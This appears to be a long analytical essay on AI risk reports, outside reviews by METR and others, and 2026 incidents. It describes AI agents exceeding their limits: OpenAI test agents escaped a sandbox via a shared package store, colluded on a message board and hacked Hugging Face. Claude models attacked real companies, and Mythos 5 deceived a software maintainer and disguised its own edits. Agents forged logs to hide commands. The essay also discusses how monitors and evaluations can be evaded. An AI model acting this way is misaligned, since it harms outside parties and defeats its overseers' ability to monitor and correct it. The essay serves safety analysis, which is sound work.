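Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats four kinds of misalignment separately: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, unknown misalignment that affects everything the model does, and misalignment that someone has deliberately engineered. Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment, so its conclusion about that kind depends heavily on a separate claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

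This report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, a Japanese trade press article, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of behavior in controlled tests. In one test, several agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

### What outside reviewers accepted and rejected

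METR, a nonprofit that evaluates whether AI models could cause catastrophes, has reviewed several of these reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, internal documents and interviews with staff. METR agreed that the risk was very low and accepted the report's conclusion on each of the nine pathways.

METR's main disagreement was with the claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning. That claim covered complex tasks, but METR thought that in simple cases a model might act on a misaligned goal almost by instinct, without writing anything down. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities and the record of earlier ones. It also rejected Anthropic's argument that a model would gain little from pretending to be less capable. METR thought a model might do so to mislead researchers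 while it waited for a better opportunity.

METR's questions during the review also revealed that Anthropic staff had misunderstood one another about how the company trained its models. The training had put some pressure on Opus 4 that probably discouraged it from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. This mattered because much of the case depended on reading that reasoning. Anthropic says the work with METR sped up changes in its practice.

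In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covers the report on Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It doubted that the alignment tests were sensitive enough, partly because the model might recognize that it was being tested. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that the tests had missed, which suggested that they might have missed more.

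METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. So much use would probably have exposed any harmful behavior that was both common and visible. But it is poor evidence about a patient saboteur, because a model might avoid acting, or act only in ways that would stay hidden for months after release, as Anthropic acknowledged in its own report. A developer also can't get this evidence before it deploys the model, when it matters most.

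The next review was harsher. In February 2026 Anthropic had also published a broader risk report with a section on models automating research and development. In May METR found that this section did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR thought a staff survey was weak evidence because it had a small sample, coarse questions and slanted framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before it automated research completely.

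METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged later, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR also wrote an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make, but it recommends the original, which covers the report as METR first received it. The original is the right version for assessing Anthropic's judgment at the time, because a later correction can't show that the company had good reasons when it first called the risk very low.

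METR's reviews of the August report differed greatly in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and described their work as relatively lightweight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

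METR's reviewers had extensive access to unpublished data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so the company may have been late to recognize that the danger was approaching.

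### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they used those models. METR assessed the companies' agents as a whole and didn't tie the timing to product launches. This matters because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, or may never release it.

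METR sorted its evidence under the headings a detective might use:

- Means: which harmful actions the agents could take
- Motive: whether they might attempt such actions
- Opportunity: whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards

For the agent with the storage bills, the means are its credentials and its knowledge of databases, the motive is the preference it acquired in training, and the opportunity is an hour when no engineer checks the queue. The deletion requires all three, so the company can prevent it by removing any one. But the three may not stay separate as models improve, because a more capable agent is also better at finding the unwatched hour and at hiding what it wants. An increase in means can therefore weaken the evidence about motive and opportunity.

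METR applied this scheme to a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

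The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the evidence on motive included 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Futurism describes one in which an OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use certain software and inserted code to erase the evidence. These incidents are good evidence that agents will deceive people to finish a task. They are weaker evidence that agents would want to run unsupervised, though an agent might do so if it helped with the task.

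The finding doesn't contradict Anthropic's verdict, because METR asked whether agents could take an early step, while Anthropic asked whether a model would contribute significantly to a catastrophe. Agents might well start a small rogue deployment that someone shuts down the same day, but Anthropic's pathway for unmonitored operation excluded episodes shorter than a few days.

METR's reassurance about large deployments also depends on someone suspecting something, because no investigation begins until then. A small deployment that nobody notices has time to grow, and Anthropic acknowledges gaps in its own monitoring.

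METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, which would test that forecast, but no second edition appears to have come out by December 2026.

### Whether the pathways cover enough

Anthropic calls its nine pathways representative, without claiming that they are complete, and argues that its general evidence would largely rule out any other severe pathway too. A model that can't carry out or conceal complex plans can't do so on an unlisted pathway either. Thomas's advice to look for broad solutions before detailed causes has the same advantage of covering causes that nobody has listed. METR agreed that low risk on all nine pathways indicated low sabotage risk overall.

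However, the general claims are weakest against single, simple acts, so omitting a pathway of that kind would do the most damage. The leak was the only pathway on the original list that Anthropic rated as both rare and easy, and none of the eight pathways for Opus 4.6 has that rating. The list therefore has no place for an agent that wipes the only copy of critical safety records with one command. In the August report, Anthropic argues separately about irreversible threats and explicitly claims that its threat modeling is adequate, which at least gives reviewers something to dispute.

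These assessments exclude some risks. METR's Frontier Risk Report left out ways that AI could indirectly undermine human control, according to URIBurner's machine-made summary, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic chose not to prioritize risks from use by ordinary customers. It said it is less able to measure and manage those risks because customers can connect Claude to any system they like and don't always reveal what is at stake. A "very low" rating from Anthropic therefore gives the database company no assurance, even if its agent runs on the same model.

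### Claims that could fail together

The reports often describe several lines of evidence as reassuring in combination. The combination is less reassuring if a single problem could undermine all of them.

Suppose that an alignment audit, a check of written reasoning and routine monitoring would each miss a dangerous goal one time in ten. If their failures were independent, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. But a model that understands its tests and monitors well enough could defeat all three. If there is a 5% chance that it does, the chance that they all miss the goal is at least 5%.

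According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledged in the August report that models may understand their testing and oversight better than its researchers believe. That would weaken both the alignment tests and the confidence that models can't exploit gaps in monitoring.

Anthropic's and METR's assessments also share a less obvious reliance on earlier models. Anthropic used similarity to previous Claude models to support all three claims in the pilot, and METR used those models' track record to discount its own main objection. The track record is informative as long as the earlier models were safe. If one of them had a harmful tendency that nobody noticed, a similar successor probably has it too, and the similarity becomes a reason for concern. Anthropic warns that it can't rely on the argument from similarity for all its future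 models.

Claude models also help to assess one another. For the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 score training tasks on whether they might reward power-seeking, and used Claude models to grade behavior and monitor the coding tool. A blind spot shared by these models could therefore affect the evidence about training, testing and safeguards. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts in key settings and found few important misses and no signs of tampering. However, they read only a handful of transcripts from SHADE-Arena. Models from another developer would also have been a more independent check.

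### What redaction costs

Anthropic removes some text from the public versions to prevent misuse or protect commercial secrets. In the pilot, the gaps were small and Anthropic marked each one. For example, readers can see that there is one more weak reason not to worry about deliberate underperformance, but the reason itself is redacted. METR saw the full text and judged the redactions reasonable. It found only two of them material to its assessment: an estimate of how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed.

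Readers lost little from redaction in this case, because an outside reviewer had seen the missing material and could tell them whether it mattered. They lost much more in November 2026, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow further acceleration and some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so readers can't check an important part of the reasoning.

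The terms of the review help limit this problem, because METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. The terms for the October review were worse, because Anthropic could veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. Still, a veto makes published reviews harder to interpret as a group, since the public may never learn of a review that a developer has blocked.

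### The system as a reader

A risk report describes which safeguards are weak, and the model it concerns may be able to read it. Anthropic can't easily apply the Air Force's rule on readers to a model that it uses throughout the company. Its technical employees can read the text redacted from the report, and Anthropic says that agents can have access similar to that of these employees. Some agents may therefore be able to open the complete version.

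Publishing safety research can also create risk through training data. While training Opus 4, Anthropic found that an early version sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI described in the company's published research, probably because it had trained on transcripts from that research. Anthropic largely eliminated the behavior before release. The case suggests that a model can learn behavior from safety research, as well as information about safeguards.

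Developers try to keep test materials out of training by adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets them find and exclude the files. This works only if the string is in every file. Anthropic reports that one published test had the string in its repository but not in the test files, so the company couldn't be sure it had excluded them. Anyone who quotes or summarizes a risk report elsewhere would also have to copy the string. In its 2025 review, METR recommended filtering training data.

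Withholding the reports would have a drawback too, since METR and other outsiders found real weaknesses by reading them. It would also protect less than it might seem to, because the pathways are general enough that a capable model could probably think of most of them unaided. Details of which monitors cover which systems are better candidates for secrecy, because they are more useful to a saboteur and less useful to the public.

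Anthropic has gone further by having Claude review the misalignment assessment, and the August report includes a section on that review. If Claude points out an error, people can check it, whatever Claude's motives. Its approval is much weaker evidence, because a model with a hidden goal would also have reason to approve.

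## What monitoring records and incidents show about the scenario lists

Most published scenarios describe events that hadn't happened at the time of writing. By the summer of 2026, analysts could compare them with months of OpenAI's monitoring records from its own coding agents, and with incidents in which agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of companies that had never agreed to take part in a test.

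### How often agents misbehave in ordinary work

OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents for five months and sorted the misbehavior it found by type and frequency. The labels below come from a second-hand summary in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal literature review that miclchen wrote with the help of an AI model. The review puts the number of agent sessions in the tens of millions.

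| Frequency | Behavior |
|---|---|
| Common, but under 1% of traffic | Getting around restrictions, deception, concealing uncertainty |
| Uncommon | Asking for unnecessary confirmation, reward hacking (getting a good score by a route the designers didn't intend) |
| Rare but severe | Unauthorized data transfer, destructive actions |
| Very rare | Planted instructions, whether the agent received them or wrote them |
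| Not seen | Deliberate underperformance, sabotage, scheming |

A log of real work also reflects how often an opportunity to do harm arises, which an experiment does not. Based on this record, the database company would rank a destructive mistake as more likely than a hijacking, and a hijacking as more likely than an agent with secret aims.

The labels are hard to turn into numbers, though. "Under 1%" of ten million sessions could be anything up to 100,000, and miclchen gives no figures for the rarer labels. The monitor also counts only what it catches. If it would catch a share d of the real cases of scheming, and n sessions contain no detected case, the 3/n rule becomes

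p ≈ 3 / (d × n)

If a perfect monitor finds no cases in ten million sessions, the highest rate not ruled out is about one session in 3.3 million. If the monitor catches only one case in a thousand, that rate rises to about one in 3,300. The lowest row of the table is the least certain because a scheming agent would try to avoid the monitor.

Public collections of incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, rely heavily on press reports, and they miss any incident that the victim never notices or decides to keep quiet. They are useful for finding kinds of failure that no analyst has listed. Neither these collections nor the 44 incidents in METR's Frontier Risk Report can be used to calculate an incident rate, because nobody knows how many agents did similar work without trouble.

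The loss of PocketOS's data and backups is the kind of case that incident records capture well, because the firm's founder described it publicly. An agent caused the loss while working with a credential that was too powerful, not during an attack or a test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent has to use a given software weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and intended each agent to work alone without internet access. The agents could install software through an internal package store that the sandboxes shared. OpenAI left out the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability.

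Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in the package store and began leaving messages there. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on this message board later attacked Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reached that figure after six days at OpenAI, with some 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

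Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could have submitted the flags they already had. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the attack did not improve their scores.

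Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. They reasoned that the work would help the group, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* reports that at least one agent stayed out after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious.

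In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but it never reached the company's products. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the agents' activity brought the store down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and resumed its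 cybersecurity tests on July 7, but by the next day the agents had a new board.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. Separate agent activity against OpenAI's network triggered OpenAI's own alert on July 19. Staff connected the two events on July 20, nine days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

### Claude and three real organizations

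OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations.

In each case, the task was to find a flag on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic had told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. As at OpenAI, the models ran without the usual product safeguards.

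In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data. It eventually recognized in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. Claude had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that everything was staged, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.

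In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own once it identified the target as real.

The earliest of these runs took place in April, and the two organizations Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. A collection of incidents that depends on victims' reports would not have included either case.

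SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's search missed a batch of transcripts, which the company came across in August while preparing material for METR. That batch contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic says the wider scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The two searches weren't independent, because the people who designed the second already knew what the four incidents looked like. Both searches could therefore have missed an incident of a different kind, even though the overlap formula suggests that none remain when a second search finds all the known cases and nothing new.

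Anthropic first described its cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. About a month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it still blamed operational security but added two alignment issues, one of which was motivated reasoning. The second account fits the transcripts better because Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing its error.

### AISI's 122 runs on the open internet

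Late in July, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been contacting outsiders since July 25. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a public software project and used invented identities to press one of them into accepting malicious code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate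 with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

AISI found no resulting harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier as a backup.

Meta then disclosed a similar accident. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company.

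### Comparing the events with earlier lists

The table below compares these events with scenarios and findings published before them. The sources are the nine pathways of Bowman and colleagues; the 2025 studies by Mylius, by Barrett and colleagues, by Lynch and colleagues, and by Stix and colleagues; and METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The matches are this report's own judgments, and broader definitions of the scenarios would produce more of them. "Absent" means absent from these works, though other people may well have described the same thing.

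| Event | Closest earlier scenario | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes PocketOS's data | Stix and colleagues graded a real case in which a coding system wiped a production database | Named |
| OpenAI staff trace an alert to the message board but let the test continue | Mylius described a security team that detects a problem and delays the shutdown | Named, with a different reason for the delay |
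| Agents tamper with records of their own actions | METR described an agent that erased the evidence of breaking an instruction | Named |
| Agents operate out of bounds for days inside OpenAI | Bowman and colleagues listed unmonitored operation; METR thought a small rogue deployment plausible | Partly covered, because OpenAI had started these agents itself |
| OpenAI's agents attack another AI company | Bowman and colleagues listed sabotage of research at another developer | Partly covered, because the agents wanted a better score |
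| Mythos 5 deceives a software maintainer | Lynch and colleagues saw agents blackmail officials to reach a goal | Partly covered, because this victim was a stranger |
| Agents in separate runs find one another and cooperate | Barrett and colleagues excluded interactions between AI agents | Absent |
| A model attacks real companies because its instructions call them simulated | None | Absent |

The scenario lists covered single events fairly well but covered combinations of events poorly. Several include part of what happened at OpenAI, but none includes the sequence in which agents with impossible tasks found one another, shared what they had discovered and attacked a third company. Mylius's delayed shutdown scenario is the closest match to a decision that people made.

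The scenarios on the lists also tended to involve the wrong motive. Much of the reassurance in Anthropic's 2025 assessment came from evidence that its model had no lasting dangerous goals. The agents in July apparently caused harm without such goals. They were trying to pass a test, as OpenAI had asked, and the harm came from how far they would go to pass it. OpenAI's monitoring record, which miclchen dates to March, already listed getting around restrictions in its top row. An analyst who started from that row might have come closer to predicting the July attack than one who started from sabotage.

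These events are also hard to classify by cause as error, hijacking or foreign goals. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm outside systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. This resembled a hijacking, but the message came from another agent in the same test.

In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) compared the test incidents with its own list of warning signs, published in February. IST matched all three groups of incidents to unauthorized resource acquisition. It also matched the Hugging Face case to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent pursues its goal in a way that no longer fits what people wanted, and the AISI case to deception and manipulation. It placed the incidents at Level 2 on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control).

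The mapping gives people at different organizations a common vocabulary, but nearly any break-in counts as unauthorized resource acquisition, so a match is weak evidence that anyone foresaw this one. IST also says that the behavior appeared "in deployment, not just in testing". The effects did reach live systems, but all of these agents were being tested. IST's rule for Level 2 depends partly on whether an incident moves from a test environment to a production one, and a single minor fault in the test setup could satisfy that condition.

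### The ground rules that failed

Analysts would naturally have assumed that a cybersecurity test was isolated, but that assumption failed in a different way each time. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Irregular's machines were connected by accident, and AISI opened the connection itself but expected the agents to use it only for downloads.

At OpenAI, the way out of the sandbox was a safeguard, the package store that OpenAI ran so that sandboxes wouldn't have to contact public software sites directly. An analyst who assumed this safeguard worked would have removed every scenario that begins with an agent on the internet. IST notes that earlier models had given up at the same obstacle, so the assumption may have looked sound until a more persistent model got out.

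OpenAI also assumed that the runs were independent, as the 3/n rule does. At AISI, 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included an unsanctioned action, against 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). These rates can't be compared as if the runs were independent, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and later agents reused what earlier ones had left.

A less obvious ground rule was that the tasks had solutions. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The remaining 700 tasks made up 7%. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

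(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Some prompts at AISI likewise led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. The database company could easily give its agent the same impression by accident, for example by asking it to halve the storage bill when no unused data is left.

Investigators also rely on the records being accurate. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts that an agent had made the log show one command while it ran another. All the cases it saw were small tests, but better forgeries would be harder to find. METR also had far too much text to read by hand, so it gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. For much of this work it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

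The problem also developed over time. Agents had been leaving notes for one another in OpenAI's package store since May 12, during training, two months before the attack. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication became more frequent over a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the activity. A study of any single agent run would have missed this increase. The Air Force's life cycle flow, which follows equipment from the factory onward, would at least have prompted someone to ask what the agents had learned before the test.

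Experts disagree about how much to blame the tests or the models. In Scientific American, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the failures differed but nobody was monitoring the agents. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute points out that people told these systems to hack, and they did. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, considers it significant that agents from several developers took forbidden routes even though their makers stand to gain billions by preventing this.

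AISI's runs lend Hobbhahn some support, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Mitchell's point still limits how far the results extend, since all these agents had orders to attack something, while the database agent has orders to tidy up. The PocketOS incident shows that an agent without orders to attack can still do great damage, but not that it would deceive a stranger to do it.

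### Hindsight

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given open internet access and no filters. IST made a similar claim in the title of its publication. But AISI, whose work includes testing such agents, says it did not anticipate the extent or severity of the agents' actions. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and was slow to revisit that judgment.

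The same bias affects the table of matches, because a scenario is much easier to recognize after the event than to pick out of a list beforehand. Mylius's delayed-shutdown scenario looks like a good prediction now, but it was listed among others, and most scenarios on any list have not occurred.

Analysts could check whether incidents match the scenario lists simply because the scenarios are broad. They would mix a few plausible fictional incidents with real ones and ask people who hadn't followed the news to match them to the lists. If the fictional incidents matched about as often as the real ones, the matches would reflect how broad the scenarios are. A better safeguard is to record, with a date, which scenarios seem most likely in the coming year, and later count both those that happened and those that didn't.

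### What developers disclose

OpenAI chose what the outside investigators could study. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. METR gives the agreed period as June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the transcripts it read date from July 7 or later. The terms excluded the message boards agents had used in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own network, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. They also excluded the question most relevant to revising a scenario list, whether July's behavior was part of a broader pattern.

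OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public. METR says that readers lost nothing important to its conclusions as a result, apart from what it notes in the text. It also acknowledges that its staff knew the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. One LessWrong reader called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates U.S. transport accidents.

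Anthropic had full control over the first account of its incidents, which listed ways they compared well with OpenAI's. Some of these differences are real, such as Claude having no barrier to break through. Anthropic also presented its newest model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism, although this was a single run and Anthropic itself warned against reading much into it.

The number of known incidents depends heavily on who has looked for them. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had made an announcement, and a company that never searches will have no incidents to disclose. IST asks whether it is a coincidence that its three cases involve only two developers' models. This may partly reflect which developers and testers looked and then published what they found, and Meta's disclosure soon added another developer to the group. Ranking developers by disclosed incidents would penalize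 those that search most thoroughly.

### Why a near miss doesn't give a rate

A near miss is an event that could have caused a serious loss but didn't, either by luck or because a safeguard worked. The malicious code at AISI was a near miss, and so was an incident inside OpenAI in which agents replaced a trusted file in the package store with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems ran that version.

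Such an event can settle whether a scenario is credible in the ordinary sense. An agent has now invented identities and lobbied a stranger, so that step is technically feasible, and an analyst using the Air Force's 1993 scales would have to raise its feasibility rating. Because the maintainer refused, the event doesn't show whether the later steps are feasible. A formal finding of credibility still requires someone with the authority to make it.

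The rate of losses is a different matter. It is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance that the last safeguard fails, and one near miss says very little about either. By the formula for clean runs, a single refusal rules out only failure rates above 95%:

1 − 0.05^(1/1) = 0.95

The rate of attempts is nearly as uncertain. If attempts occur independently at a constant rate, observing one in a year gives a 95% confidence interval from about one every 40 years to about 5.6 a year. The agents' abilities also changed during that year, so the assumption of a constant rate is doubtful.

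More events don't help much unless analysts also know how many opportunities there were for them to occur. Anthropic's original search found 6 harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found 10 in 122, or about one in 12. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times higher, although both organizations tested some of the same models in the same year. Anthropic's total includes many kinds of test, while AISI's covers one hard challenge with unrestricted internet access.

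The figures also depend on what is treated as one incident. Anthropic treated four runs against one company as a single incident. AISI declared one incident and listed 19 actions within it. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were reading the same message board, so for most purposes they count as one attack.

The database company could not determine from either rate how often its own agent will do harm. It could make a better estimate by counting the agent's tasks, the times the agent tried something it had no permission to do, and the times a person or an automatic control stopped it.

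## Who decides that a scenario is credible, and by what standard

Even with good counts of what its agent attempts, the database company would need someone to decide which scenarios require a response. The engineer who set up the agent knows it best but may be reluctant to conclude that it has too many permissions. For nuclear weapons, the Air Force leaves this decision to a federal agency responsible for the relevant type of vulnerability. AI developers mostly make the decision themselves, and outsiders take part in one of four ways.

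| Arrangement | Who chooses the scenarios | Who sees the evidence | Who provides the resources | Who can compel action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the developer's own case | The developer | The reviewer, including some unpublished material | The developer supplies documents and staff time | Only the developer |
| Independent assessment | The outsider | The outsider, as far as the developer grants access | Taxpayers, if a government institute does the work | Only the developer |
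| Evaluators embedded in the company | Both sides, by agreement | The evaluators, within agreed limits | The developer supplies tools and computing | Only the developer |
| Legally required audit | The legislature and the auditor | The auditor | Usually the audited company | The state |

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports belong in the top row. METR can object that a pathway is missing, but it starts from Anthropic's list. AISI chose its own scenarios when it tested GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. In the first three arrangements, an assessor can publish criticism or withdraw but can't stop a model.

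### Evaluators inside the company

METR and Redwood Research tested the embedded arrangement at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices and could see internal code and documentation, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. A reviewer with only a written safety argument would probably have missed it, because OpenAI couldn't have described a flaw it didn't know about.

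OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, on narrower terms that thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length:

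- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (RL), the kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce has six weeks to check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
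- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

As thezvi points out, none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is normally one of an auditor's main tasks.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert about the agents' message board. An evaluator who can see models and test results but not staff conversations could easily miss such a decision. OpenAI told NPR that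 there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

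Employees may still hesitate to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who was lead author on the safety case sketch that Mylius analyzed. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the firings give other staff a new reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

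### The rules in December 2026

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk, including loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the developers that sign it to evaluating and reducing systemic risks. They are supposed to develop risk scenarios and bring in independent external evaluators, but may proceed without the evaluators if they have searched and found none who are qualified. Carlucci and colleagues point out that neither text defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight.

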